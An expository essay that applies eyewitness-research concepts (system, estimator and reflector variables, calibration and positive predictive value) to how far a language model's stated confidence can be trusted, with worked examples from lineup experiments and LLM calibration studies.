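# System and estimator variables as a framework for judging the confidence of AI systems

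## What a stated confidence is worth, for a witness and for a language model

In an eyewitness identification, a person who saw a crime tries to pick out whoever committed it, usually from a set of photographs. Police and juries rely on these identifications. Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, cite a count by the Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free wrongly convicted people. About 70% of the 350 convictions that DNA evidence had overturned in the United States by 2017 involved a witness who had identified an innocent suspect.

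In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells proposed dividing the influences on a witness's accuracy into system variables, which the justice system can set in advance, such as the wording of the instructions given to the witness, and estimator variables, which it cannot, such as the distance between the witness and the crime. The distinction may also help with large language models. A company that builds a product on such a model chooses the model's instructions but usually cannot control what the model learned in training. Witnesses and models can both state how confident they are in what they report. How far to trust that statement depends on how it came about and on what one means by accuracy.

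### A photo lineup, from the crime to the confidence statement

Suppose a man robs a shop and the cashier sees his face for ten seconds. She describes him to the police, and some days later the detectives have a suspect. They prepare a lineup, which American police usually do with photographs and call a photo array. *Eyewitness Identification* (Yates, 2017), a memorandum from the then Deputy Attorney General, sets out how US federal agencies should do this. One photograph shows the suspect. At least five others show fillers, people the police know to be innocent and who fit the cashier's description well enough that the suspect does not stand out. If the suspect has a scar, the fillers should have one too, or the officer should black out the same spot in every photograph.

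The officer who shows the photographs should ideally not know which one is the suspect, because even an unintended gesture can steer a witness. He reads instructions telling the cashier that the group "may or may not contain" the person who committed the crime, that it is acceptable not to recognise anyone, and that the investigation will continue whether or not she chooses. If she points to a photograph, he asks her to state in her own words how confident she is. If her reply is vague ("I think it's #4"), he asks what she means. He records the session or writes down her reply as close to word for word as he can. He does not tell her whether she picked the suspect, since confirmation can raise a witness's confidence without changing what she remembers. According to the memorandum, he asks about her confidence at once because confidence at the first identification is often a better guide to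 accuracy than confidence at the trial.

Local practice only partly matches this. The National Policing Institute surveyed American police agencies in 2020 and received 187 replies, a response rate of 22%. Among the agencies that used photo arrays, 84% collected confidence statements. But more than half of the respondents did not know of the recent research showing that a witness's initial confidence strongly predicts accuracy, so many departments may be collecting these statements without knowing their value as evidence.

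In a real lineup, nobody in the room knows whether the suspect is the criminal, so psychologists who want to count witnesses' errors stage the crime themselves. In the usual experiment, as Semmler and colleagues describe it, each participant watches a mock crime and later sees six or eight photographs. Some participants get a target-present lineup, which contains the perpetrator and several fillers, people known to be innocent. The others get a target-absent lineup, which contains only fillers. The researchers can label one of these fillers the "innocent suspect", although in a fair lineup he doesn't stand out to the witness.

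A participant who sees a target-present lineup can pick the perpetrator, pick a filler or reject the lineup. In a target-absent lineup, the participant can pick the innocent suspect, pick a filler or correctly reject the lineup. Picking an innocent suspect is the dangerous mistake. Picking a filler is also a mistake, but it puts nobody in danger because the police already know that the filler is innocent.

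### An exchange with a language model

Now suppose that a library puts an assistant on its website to answer reference questions. The library is the deployer, the organisation that builds a product on a model that someone else, the developer, has trained. It writes instructions that the model receives before every question, for example to answer briefly and to add a percentage for how sure it is. A visitor, the user, asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The model receives the instructions and the question as one stretch of text, its context, and extends that text piece by piece. It produces a name, Sugeno, and then "90%". That figure is the stated confidence, and the model generates it as text in the same way as the name.

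The award question comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which uses it in a format close to a lineup. The researchers gave the model four options: the right one, a similar wrong one (Kazuo Tanaka), a dissimilar wrong one (Linus Pauling) and an unrelated one (Golden Gate). They then showed the model the question, the options and its own answer, and had it place its confidence in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a later phase, they warned the model that some questions might have no correct option and offered a fifth choice, to abstain. Every question did have a correct option, but the warning serves the same purpose as the "may or may not contain" sentence that the officer reads to the cashier.

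When a witness picks a filler from a lineup, the police immediately know she has made a mistake. But a user who gets a wrong name from the library's assistant can't tell, because he asked without knowing the answer. Ordinary questions also come without a list of options, so the user has only the answer and whatever confidence comes with it.

### Signals that the user does not see

A language model's stated confidence is only one of several measures of its confidence. Others use the model's inner workings or its behaviour over repeated attempts, and anyone who reports a model's confidence has to say which measure they are using.

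A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The sequence likelihood combines the probabilities of the tokens that it actually wrote. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, use the version that corrects for length:

c = exp[(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | everything before it)]

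T is the number of tokens in the answer, and c, the length-corrected likelihood, is the geometric mean of their probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and c is its cube root, about 0.71.

Another internal signal is P(True). To compute it, one shows the model a question with the model's own answer, asks it to choose between "A. True" and "B. False", and reads off the probability it gives to the letter A. Measuring agreement among samples requires no access to probabilities. One asks the model the same question several times, for example 20, with some randomness in how it picks its tokens, and takes the share of answers that match the one being judged. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines both measures this way. Researchers also train small classifiers, called probes,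 on the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users, and other programs that act on a model's output, see only the text. The model's stated confidence is therefore the natural counterpart of the cashier's statement. Nobody can directly measure how strong the cashier's memory of the face is, but a model's developer, and sometimes its deployer, can compare its stated confidence with the signals behind it.

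A language model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence poorly. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, collected stated confidence, probe outputs and sample agreement from five small models of the Qwen2.5 family. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe's output was 0.086, where 1 means that the two rank the answers in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) also found no significant correlation between stated and internal confidence in machine translation.

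A model's stated confidence does carry information. In the translation experiments, it found errors about as well as the internal signals did, or better, depending on the model. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did, but that it still helped predict when a model would abstain after they had accounted for those probabilities. The two therefore seem to carry partly different information. There are two families of measures for how much each is worth.

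### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a large batch of answers, not of any single answer.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, ignores the sign, and averages these gaps with each group weighted by its size:

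ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − confidence of group|

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 70 right, and it states 60% on the other 100 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This average hides the fact that all of the miscalibration is in the 90% answers. A user can rely on the stated 60%, but a 90% answer is three times as likely to be wrong as its stated confidence implies.

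Measured values for real models are often much worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues computed the ECE of several signals on three sets of questions. The figures below are for the first answer that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave to each question. A value of 10 corresponds to the 0.10 in the example.

| Signal | TriviaQA (trivia) | SciQ (science) | NQ (search queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 | 7.3 | 24.1 |
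| Agreement among samples | 19.8 | 33.0 | 20.9 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 18.2 | 32.8 |
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 15.1 | 41.7 |

No signal is best on every set of questions. Sequence likelihood does far better than the others on trivia and science but worse than sample agreement on the search queries, where the stated confidence is off by more than 40 points on average. An ECE applies to a particular combination of model, signal and question set, and it also changes with the number of groups into which the analyst sorts the answers. Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.050 for their probe with 15 groups and 0.034 with 10, using the same data.

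Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model in the example got 130 of 200 right. Had it stated 65% every time, its ECE would have fallen from 0.10 to 0, but its stated confidence would not have helped the user tell safer answers from riskier ones.

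### Discriminability and positive predictive value

Research on witnesses has two other measures for sorting right from wrong. Semmler and colleagues carefully distinguish them because "accuracy" is used for both.

Both start from two rates. The hit rate (HR) is the share of target-present lineups in which the witness picks the guilty suspect. The false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of target-absent lineups in which the witness picks the innocent suspect. If researchers have not named an innocent suspect, they estimate the number of innocent-suspect picks by dividing all the filler picks from target-absent lineups by the number of faces in a lineup.

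Discriminability is how well a procedure, or a witness under given conditions, separates guilty suspects from innocent ones overall. It is high when the hit rate is high and the false alarm rate is low. One common measure is d', the distance in standard deviations between the average memory signals from guilty and innocent faces. Another is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each level of confidence.

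Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the probability that an identification which a witness has already made is correct. Besides the two rates it depends on the base rate p, the share of lineups in which the suspect really is guilty:

PPV = pHR / [pHR + (1 − p)FAR]

The numerator is the share of all lineups that end in a correct identification of the suspect, and the denominator is that share plus the share that end in a false identification of the suspect.

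Semmler and colleagues give an example in which ten suspects, five guilty and five innocent, go through a lineup. Witnesses identify three of the guilty (HR = .60) and one of the innocent (FAR = .20), which gives a d' of about 1. Three of the four identified suspects are guilty, so the PPV is .75. If five guilty and ten innocent suspects go through the same lineup, witnesses still identify three of the guilty but now identify two of the innocent. The hit rate, false alarm rate and d' stay the same, but the PPV drops to 3/5, or .60. The formula gives the same result with p = 1/3: .20 / (.20 + .133) = .60.

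HR divided by FAR is 3, so an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by three, whatever they were before. Even odds become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 2 become 3 to 2. An identification by the same witness with the same memory therefore deserves less trust if detectives put people into lineups on weak evidence.

PPV can also vary with confidence while the base rate and discriminability stay the same. At the rates above, 100 target-present and 100 target-absent lineups yield 60 correct and 20 false identifications. Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses made 40 of the correct identifications and 9 of the false ones with high confidence. The PPV is then 40/49, or .82, for high-confidence identifications and 20/31, or .65, for the rest. Counting only the high-confidence identifications raises the PPV but leaves d' at about 1, because the correct and false identification rates both fall.

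Semmler and colleagues, following their co-author Laura Mickes, match each measure to the person who needs it. A police chief choosing between two lineup procedures should look at discriminability, which measures how well a procedure separates guilty suspects from innocent ones. A juror has one witness, who made one identification with a certain degree of confidence, and needs the probability that it is correct. Failures to identify a guilty suspect count against a procedure, but they are not relevant to the juror's question.

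### The same two measures for a model

For a language model, a right answer corresponds to a guilty suspect, a wrong answer to an innocent one, and stating high confidence to making an identification. Discriminability is then how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model that stated 65% every time scores exactly 0.5. The one that split its answers between 90% and 60% scores only about 0.56, because it gave 30 of its 70 wrong answers with 90% confidence.

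The PPV formula also applies to a language model. In the example, the base rate is the model's accuracy, p = 130/200 = .65. The model gave 70 of its 130 right answers at 90% confidence, a hit rate of .54, and 30 of its 70 wrong answers at 90%, a false alarm rate of .43. The formula gives a PPV of .70, which matches the 70 right answers out of 100 in the calibration example. Calibration can therefore be seen as a comparison of the stated confidence with the PPV at that confidence.

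If users asked the same model harder questions, and it got only 40% of them right while its hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, the PPV of a 90% answer would fall to about .46. The library's assistant would then be wrong more often than right when it stated 90%, and the screen would look the same. The drop would be smaller if the model lowered its confidence on hard questions, but a deployer cannot assume that it does.

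Like the police chief, a deployer choosing between two models, or between two ways of asking for a confidence, needs to know about discriminability, while a user with one answer needs to know the PPV, as the juror does. A good ECE is not enough to determine either, as data from Ghosh and colleagues illustrate. They compared three signals on the same 842 answers, 28% of which were right, after statistically rescaling the signals to fit the data. Alongside ECE, they report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. They also report resolution, a component of the Brier score that is higher when the accuracy of the separate confidence groups lies further from the overall average.

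| Signal | ECE (10 groups) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst score on every other measure. Its ECE was low because its values stayed close to the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the rescaled value never went above 0.50. Sample agreement had twice the calibration error but also twice the resolution. The models were small, and the comparison covers a third of the combinations that the study set out to test, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere. The pattern, however, has an arithmetical explanation. Rescaling can close the gap between confidence and accuracy, but if it keeps the answers in the same order, as the standard method that Kumaran and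 colleagues used does, it leaves the AUROC unchanged. A deployer can therefore use rescaling to correct a model that is overconfident across the board, but not to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is equally sure of both.

Some current models state high confidence in nearly every answer. Wang and colleagues drew ten answers per question from three recent small models on a set of mathematics problems, and fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5. The values clustered at a few high numbers for both right and wrong answers. When nearly every answer comes with high confidence, HR and FAR are both close to 1, so PPV is close to p, and a high-confidence answer is about as likely to be right as the model's answers to such questions are overall.

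Deployers will seldom find these figures already published. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The older GPT-4 report did include calibration results. The measurement requires only a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. To measure the PPV, though, deployers need answers to their own users' questions, because the base rate depends on those questions.

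## System variables and estimator variables in eyewitness research

Besides the base rate, the PPV of an identification depends on the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Many circumstances can change both, such as whether the robber wore a hat or whether the officer told the witness that she could choose nobody. Wells (1978), in *Applied Eyewitness-Testimony Research*, divided such circumstances into system variables, which can be manipulated in actual criminal cases, and estimator variables, which cannot. The structure of a lineup is a system variable, and the characteristics of the witness are estimator variables.

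Other system variables are the number of fillers, how the police choose them and how they question the witness. Other estimator variables are the witness's stress during the crime, how long she had to look at the criminal's face and anything that distracted her. A psychologist can vary stress or viewing time in a laboratory, but nobody can do so in a real robbery. They are called estimator variables because investigators and courts have to estimate their influence afterwards.

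### The argument for studying system variables first

Wells argued that research on system variables would generally do more for criminal justice than research on estimator variables, mainly because it can prevent errors. If psychologists find that a certain instruction leads witnesses to pick innocent people, the police can reword it before the next lineup. If they find instead that people rarely recognise a face they saw from 40 metres away, the police cannot change how far away a witness was. That finding is useful only in court, where it can affect how much jurors believe her, and by then she has already made any mistake. Jurors who learn to distrust long-distance identifications will also distrust the correct ones.

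Courts also know more about system variables than about estimator variables. The police have the wording of the instructions, and they generally photograph the lineup, so a court can check later whether the suspect stood out. But often only the witness can tell the court how long she saw the robber or how far away he was, and if she remembers his face poorly, she may remember the viewing conditions poorly too.

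Wells also expected estimator variables to interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. If a hat hides more of a face in bad light than in good light, an expert can't simply add the usual effect of a hat to the usual effect of bad light. In 1983 the psychologists McCloskey and Egeth objected that the effects of estimator variables were inconsistent from study to study.

*Estimator and System Variables in Eyewitness Identification* states explicitly that the distinction carries no presumption about which kind of variable matters more to accuracy. Darkness may prevent more correct identifications than a careless instruction does, but on Wells's argument the instruction would still be the better thing to study, because the police can rewrite it. The argument has had a lasting influence on research and police practice. The Association for Psychological Science calls the 1978 article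 the impetus for reforming identification procedures.

Cutler, Penrod and Martens (1987), in *The Reliability of Eyewitness Identification*, thought the pessimism about estimator variables might be unwarranted. They argued that a court that knows something about the effect of a disguise will decide better than one that knows nothing, even if it has to take the witness's word for the details. Jurors already weigh many kinds of evidence, they reasoned, and should be able to weigh this too. They also argued that nobody had convincingly shown system variables to be more informative, and that a better lineup procedure helps only if the police can fit it into their work.

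They presented these points as hypotheses that needed testing. They could already answer the charge of inconsistency with a meta-analysis by Shapiro and Penrod (1986), which statistically pooled 128 face-recognition experiments with more than 16,500 participants. Disguises, viewing time and the distinctiveness of the face all had large and reliable effects on d'.

### Both kinds of variable in one experiment

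Cutler and colleagues then varied 14 factors in a single experiment, each at two levels. Running every combination would have required 2^14, or 16,384, conditions. They used a small fraction of these, chosen so that they could still measure the effect of each factor and each pair of factors.

The participants were 165 psychology students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each watched a video of nearly four minutes in which an armed man robs a woman, then saw a video lineup of eight people, shown one at a time, either within half an hour or a week later. The robber was in the lineup for 72 students but not for the other 93. Half of the students received instructions that explicitly offered the option of rejecting the lineup. The others could also reject it, but their instructions did not offer the option.

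When the robber was in the lineup, 43% of the students picked him and 52% picked a filler. When he was absent, 68% still picked someone. The table shows, for eight of the factors, the share of students who correctly picked the robber or rejected a lineup without him.

| Factor | Under police control? | Correct decisions | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber's hat | No | 45% without, 27% with | Yes |
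| Gun | No | 46% hidden, 26% visible | Yes |
| What the student attended to | No | 44% faces, 28% objects | Yes |
| Which robbery | No | 55% liquor store, 17% lakeside path | Yes |
| Time the robber was visible | No | 41% at 30 seconds, 31% at 75 seconds | No |
| Delay before the lineup | Partly | 30% same day, 42% one week | Yes |
| Option to reject the lineup | Yes | 48% offered, 24% not offered | Yes |
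| Search through police photographs first | Yes | 31% no search, 41% search | No |

Both kinds of variable affected accuracy. The lineup instructions made a difference of 24 percentage points, the gun 20 and the hat 18. The largest gap, 38 points, was between the two robberies, which had different robbers and settings. These figures can't show which kind of variable matters more in general, because the size of an effect depends on how strongly the experimenters varied the factor. For example, a ski mask would presumably have reduced accuracy more than the hat did.

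The instructions mainly affected false identifications. When the robber was present, 46% of students picked him with the explicit offer and 43% without it. When he was absent, 45% picked someone with the offer and 90% without it. But in a real case, most of those mistaken picks would be of fillers. Semmler and colleagues describe the convention of dividing the rate of mistaken picks by the number of people in the lineup. With eight people, this gives false alarm rates of about .06 with the offer and .11 without it. If half of all lineups contain the guilty person, the PPV is about .89 with the offer and .79 without it.

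Cutler and colleagues tested 78 pairs of factors for interactions and found four significant ones, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level. They concluded that researchers could reasonably concentrate on the separate effects. But with about 40 students for each combination of two levels, the test could detect only large interactions. By a rough calculation from the paper's error variance, the effect of the hat would have had to differ by about 24 percentage points between videos with a visible gun and videos with a hidden one to be significant. That is more than the hat's average effect, so the experiment could have missed interactions large enough to matter in court.

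Other results fit the critics' view better. Students who saw the robber for longer did no better, although the meta-analysis had found that viewing time matters. Those who waited a week before seeing the lineup did better than those who saw it at once, a result Cutler and colleagues called counterintuitive. They suggested that 30 seconds may be long enough to learn a face, and that a very fresh image of the robber may mislead a witness if the lineup shows him from a slightly different angle. The experiment tested neither explanation.

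The experiment also supported Wells's worry about relying on the witness's own account. Students who had seen the robber for 30 seconds estimated the time at 82 seconds on average, and those who had seen him for 75 seconds estimated 106. A juror who believed the first group would think they had seen him for longer than the second group really had. Cutler and colleagues proposed telling courts about this tendency to overestimate. That would help jurors discount such estimates in general, but it wouldn't show how long a particular witness had seen the culprit.

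Jurors may also draw the wrong conclusion from facts they have. Students who remembered more incidental details, such as the colour of the victim's sweater, identified the robber less accurately (a correlation of −.21). Wells and Leippe had found the same pattern in 1981, and their mock jurors gave less credit to witnesses who got such details wrong. Jurors can weigh this kind of evidence sensibly only if somebody tells them that better memory for incidental details tends to accompany less accurate identification.

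### Cases that are hard to classify

Wells's definition easily classifies a dark street or a badly worded instruction, but the delay between the crime and the lineup is harder to classify. *Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification* counts it as an estimator variable, while *European exonerations*, a study of wrongful convictions in Europe, counts the timing of identification procedures as a system variable. Suppose that a robbery happens on 1 March, the detectives first have a suspect on 21 March, and they show the witness a lineup on 4 April. They could do little about the first 20 days beyond investigating faster, but they could have shortened the other 14. In a survey of cases from the Houston police's robbery division, which Semmler and colleagues cite, the median delay was two and a half weeks. The median alone is not enough to tell how much of the delay the police could have avoided,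 because that depends on when they first had a suspect in each case.

Feedback is also hard to classify. In *State v. Almaraz* (2013), the Idaho Supreme Court listed confirming feedback from co-witnesses as an estimator variable that makes an identification less reliable, alongside stress, poor lighting and intoxication. But officers can also give feedback, for example by saying "good, that's our man", and police departments can forbid this. Both kinds of feedback can raise the confidence that the witness later expresses in court, and they differ mainly in who gives them. Police can even partly control co-witness feedback, because although they cannot stop witnesses from comparing memories before officers arrive, an officer at the scene can separate them and ask them not to discuss the lineup.

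The same factor can also be a system variable for one person and an estimator variable for another. Police may show photographs simultaneously (all at once) or sequentially (one after another). Semmler and colleagues, following Mickes (2015), explain that this format is a system variable for a police chief, who can choose it, but an estimator variable for a juror, who hears about a lineup that has already taken place. Semmler and colleagues compare this to medicine, where a hospital chooses between two tests for diabetes, but a doctor with a positive result wants to know how likely the patient is to have the disease.

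The juror still knows more about the lineup format than about the viewing distance, because the police have a record of the format. Wells's argument relied on two advantages of system variables, that people can change them and that their levels are known, but a variable can have one without the other. A security camera can show exactly how long the robber was in view, although nobody could have changed that. An officer can avoid glancing at the suspect's photograph, but if he does glance at it and nobody is filming, the court will probably never know.

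The person who controls a variable may also work outside the justice system. Cutler and colleagues mention that some employers instruct bank tellers to pay close attention to a robber's face. They tested a similar instruction, listed in the table as attention to faces, and it raised correct decisions from 28% to 44%. A teller's attention during a robbery is an estimator variable for the police, but the bank can influence it beforehand through training.

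Whether a factor counts as a system variable therefore depends on who might change it and when they would have to do so. The National Academies' *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) defines system variables as those that the justice system can influence by enforcing standards and training police officers. This definition treats the system as one actor, which suits a body that writes recommendations for all of it. But an individual officer may have to read out a form that his department wrote, and he cannot change the wording when he reads it.

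### Reflector variables

Stress, lighting and lineup instructions affect the accuracy of an identification. A witness's confidence is instead what Wells in 2020 called a reflector variable. Greenspan, Lyman and Heaton, in *Assessing Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements Using Natural Language Processing*, define reflector variables as things a witness does during or after the identification procedure that are associated with her accuracy. The terminology database Loterre lists decision times and the reasoning witnesses speak aloud as other examples.

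A witness who gets a good view of a robber forms a stronger memory, which makes her more likely to choose correctly, more confident, and quicker to decide. Her confidence is therefore evidence of her accuracy, though it does not cause it. If an officer talks her into saying she is certain, her choice is no more likely to be right, and her stated confidence becomes weaker evidence of her accuracy. This is why feedback does harm even after the identification.

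Wells had already suggested in 1978 that research on estimator variables might avoid its practical problems by studying the individual witness instead of the situation. Conditions before and during the crime would affect some response that researchers could measure, such as what the witness reports about herself, and that response would be statistically related to accuracy. This approach could help when those conditions are unknown. For example, if distance weakens a witness's memory and the weaker memory lowers her confidence, a court can learn something about her accuracy from her confidence without knowing how far away she stood.

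For a long time the evidence did not seem to support this use of confidence. Cutler and colleagues cite reviews that put the average correlation between confidence and accuracy at .08 and .25, and they found .20 in their own experiment. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, note that the American legal system had increasingly accepted that confidence reveals little about accuracy. That view has since changed for the confidence a witness states when first identifying someone from a fair lineup.

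Whether a behaviour works as a reflector variable also depends on the witness. Price and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Reflector variables in augmented reality lineups*, showed videos of a staged laptop theft to 152 adults and 143 children aged 8 to 13. The participants then viewed lineups through goggles that displayed the people as life-like holograms, which they could walk up to. Adults and children who decided faster were more often right. More confident adults were also more often right, but children who claimed 90–100% confidence identified suspects only about as accurately as those who claimed less than 60%.

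The children's behaviour was more useful. Assuming a fair lineup, Price and Fitzgerald estimated that 92% of suspect identifications were correct when the child took less than 30 seconds, against 72% when the child took more than 90. A child who recognises the thief at once has no need to move closer for a better look, and the estimate was 89% for children who moved less than 10 centimetres towards the lineup, against 65% for those who moved more than two metres.

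Their finding on children's confidence is not settled. Winsor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which very confident children had also appeared unreliable. After dividing the mistaken identifications by the number of people in the lineup, they found that highly confident children were right about 86% of the time. Other researchers have had some success with simpler scales, such as pictures of cups holding different amounts of water. A ten-year-old's feeling of confidence does carry information, but the child may find it hard to express as a percentage.

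Adults don't all use the same words for the same degree of confidence either. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of two witnesses who both say they are "pretty confident", one meaning 80% and the other 60%. Earlier studies had found that people misread a confidence statement more often when the witness adds a reason, such as remembering the man's bushy eyebrows. Greenspan and colleagues trained a language model to sort such statements into low, medium and high confidence, treating the witnesses' own numbers as the correct answers. The model correctly sorted 71% of the statements that were not in its training data.

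Although a witness's confidence is a reflector variable, the way the police ask for it is a system variable, because they decide whether to ask for a number as well as words.

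## Which factors break the link between a witness's confidence and accuracy

Asking a witness how sure she is helps a court only if her confidence still indicates accuracy when she saw the criminal badly. A juror may hear that a witness was certain when she picked the defendant but had seen the robber from the far side of a car park. Semmler and colleagues argue that poor viewing conditions make confident identifications rarer but hardly less trustworthy. They quote and disagree with the instructions New Jersey judges give jurors, which say that distance raises the risk of a mistaken identification and that confidence is "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

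### The optimality hypothesis

The opposing view dates from 1980, when the psychologist Kenneth Deffenbacher proposed the optimality hypothesis, which holds that confidence tracks accuracy more closely when conditions for seeing and remembering a face are better. In 2008 he explained why bad conditions should weaken the link. A witness who remembers the culprit poorly will more often find strangers familiar and the culprit unfamiliar, and will also be more likely to give right and wrong judgments the same confidence rating.

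The hypothesis is about the correlation between confidence and accuracy across many witnesses, and that correlation can mislead. Suppose 90 of 100 witnesses say they are 90% sure, and 81 of them are right. The other ten say 80%, and eight are right. Their confidence matches their accuracy perfectly, but the correlation is only about .10, because nearly everyone gave the same rating and nearly everyone was right. Juslin and colleagues pointed out this problem in 1996. It may be one reason the older reviews, which averaged such correlations, made confidence look almost uninformative.

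A juror needs to know the PPV (the probability that an identification is correct) at the witness's stated level of confidence. If the optimality hypothesis applies to this measure too, a witness who says "95%" after a bad view should be wrong more often than one who says "95%" after a good view. Researchers can test this by showing a culprit to some people under good conditions and to others under bad ones, then comparing the PPV of each group's most confident identifications.

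### Why confident witnesses might stay accurate

Semmler and colleagues start from a standard model of recognition memory, in which each face in a lineup gives the witness a memory signal. Signals from innocent faces have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Signals from the culprit's face have the same standard deviation but a higher mean, d'. The witness considers the face with the strongest signal and compares that signal with three criteria, c1, c2 and c3. If the signal is below c1, she rejects the lineup. Otherwise she picks that face, with low confidence if the signal is between c1 and c2, medium confidence if it is between c2 and c3, and high confidence if it is above c3.

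How much a signal is worth as evidence depends on how much more often the culprit's face produces it than an innocent face does. This is the likelihood ratio, L. For a signal of strength x, the two bell curves give

L = exp(d'x − d'²/2)

and solving for x gives the place where a criterion must lie for a witness to demand a particular ratio:

x = ln(L)/d' + d'/2

Under the constant-likelihood-ratio account, witnesses keep L about the same for each level of confidence, however well they saw the culprit. Their criteria must therefore spread apart when d' falls. Moving one standard deviation up the scale of signal strength multiplies L by e^d', which is 5.6 when d' is 1.73 but only 3.3 when d' is 1.20. A witness who had a poor view therefore needs a larger increase in familiarity to justify the same step up in confidence.

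The other term, d'/2, moves every criterion to the left when d' falls, because the point where a face is equally likely to be the culprit's or a stranger's lies halfway between the two averages. The two effects nearly cancel out for a lenient criterion, but the first effect is larger for a strict one, so a strict criterion moves to the right. The table applies the formula to the ratios that Semmler and colleagues estimated from the distance experiment described below.

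| Criterion for | L | Position if d' = 1.73 | Position if d' = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a face at all (c1) | 2.54 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Medium confidence (c2) | 5.62 | 1.86 | 2.04 |
| High confidence (c3) | 13.34 | 2.36 | 2.76 |

Suppose that half of all lineups contain the culprit and that each lineup has six faces. With a d' of 1.73, the model gives a PPV of about 97% for high-confidence identifications of the suspect. If d' falls to 1.20 and witnesses leave c3 where it was, the PPV drops to about 93%, which more than doubles the share of mistakes. If they move c3 to 2.76, the PPV drops only to about 95%. It still falls because the account fixes the likelihood ratio at the criterion, not the average ratio of all the signals above it. With the lower d' and stricter criterion, witnesses identify the culprit with high confidence in only about 6% of the lineups that contain him, compared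 with 26% at the original d' and criterion.

Wixted and Gaitan suggested in 2002 that people learn how sure to be from everyday mistakes, not by calculating ratios of bell curves in their heads. Someone who has waved at a stranger across the street, thinking it was a friend, learns to want a better match before feeling sure about a distant face. If this is right, witnesses can adjust their confidence only for conditions they notice and have some experience of.

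### The distance experiment

Semmler and colleagues tested the account on data that Lindsay and colleagues published in 2008. Researchers had approached about 1,300 people going about their day and asked each to look for about ten seconds at one of 11 research assistants, who stood 4 to 15 metres away for some participants and 20 to 50 metres away for others. Some participants took the lineup test on the spot, and others took it online a day later, which is closer to what real witnesses do.

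The table shows the results of the delayed test. "Guilty" is the number of people who picked the right person from a lineup that included them, and "innocent" is the number who picked anyone from a lineup without that person. At the short distance, 69 lineups included the person and 117 did not. At the long distance, 85 did and 107 did not. The PPVs assume equal base rates.

| Confidence | Guilty, short | Innocent, short | PPV, short | Guilty, long | Innocent, long | PPV, long |
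|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 11 | 26 | 81% | 13 | 36 | 73% |
| 70–80% | 9 | 17 | 84% | 14 | 11 | 91% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 6 | 97% | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| All | 40 | 49 | 89% | 32 | 49 | 83% |

Distance made the task harder. People picked the right person in 40 of 69 lineups (58%) at the short distance and in 32 of 85 (38%) at the long one, and the estimated d' fell from 1.73 to 1.20. But the positive predictive value (PPV) of high-confidence identifications hardly changed. At the long distance, the high-confidence hit rate was 5/85, or .059, and the false alarm rate was 2/107 divided by the six faces in the lineup, or .003. The PPV was .059/(.059 + .003), or about 95%.

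That 95% is based on only seven people. If four people instead of two had confidently picked someone from a lineup that didn't include the right person, it would have been 90%. The 97% for the short distance is based on 26 people, which is better but still few.

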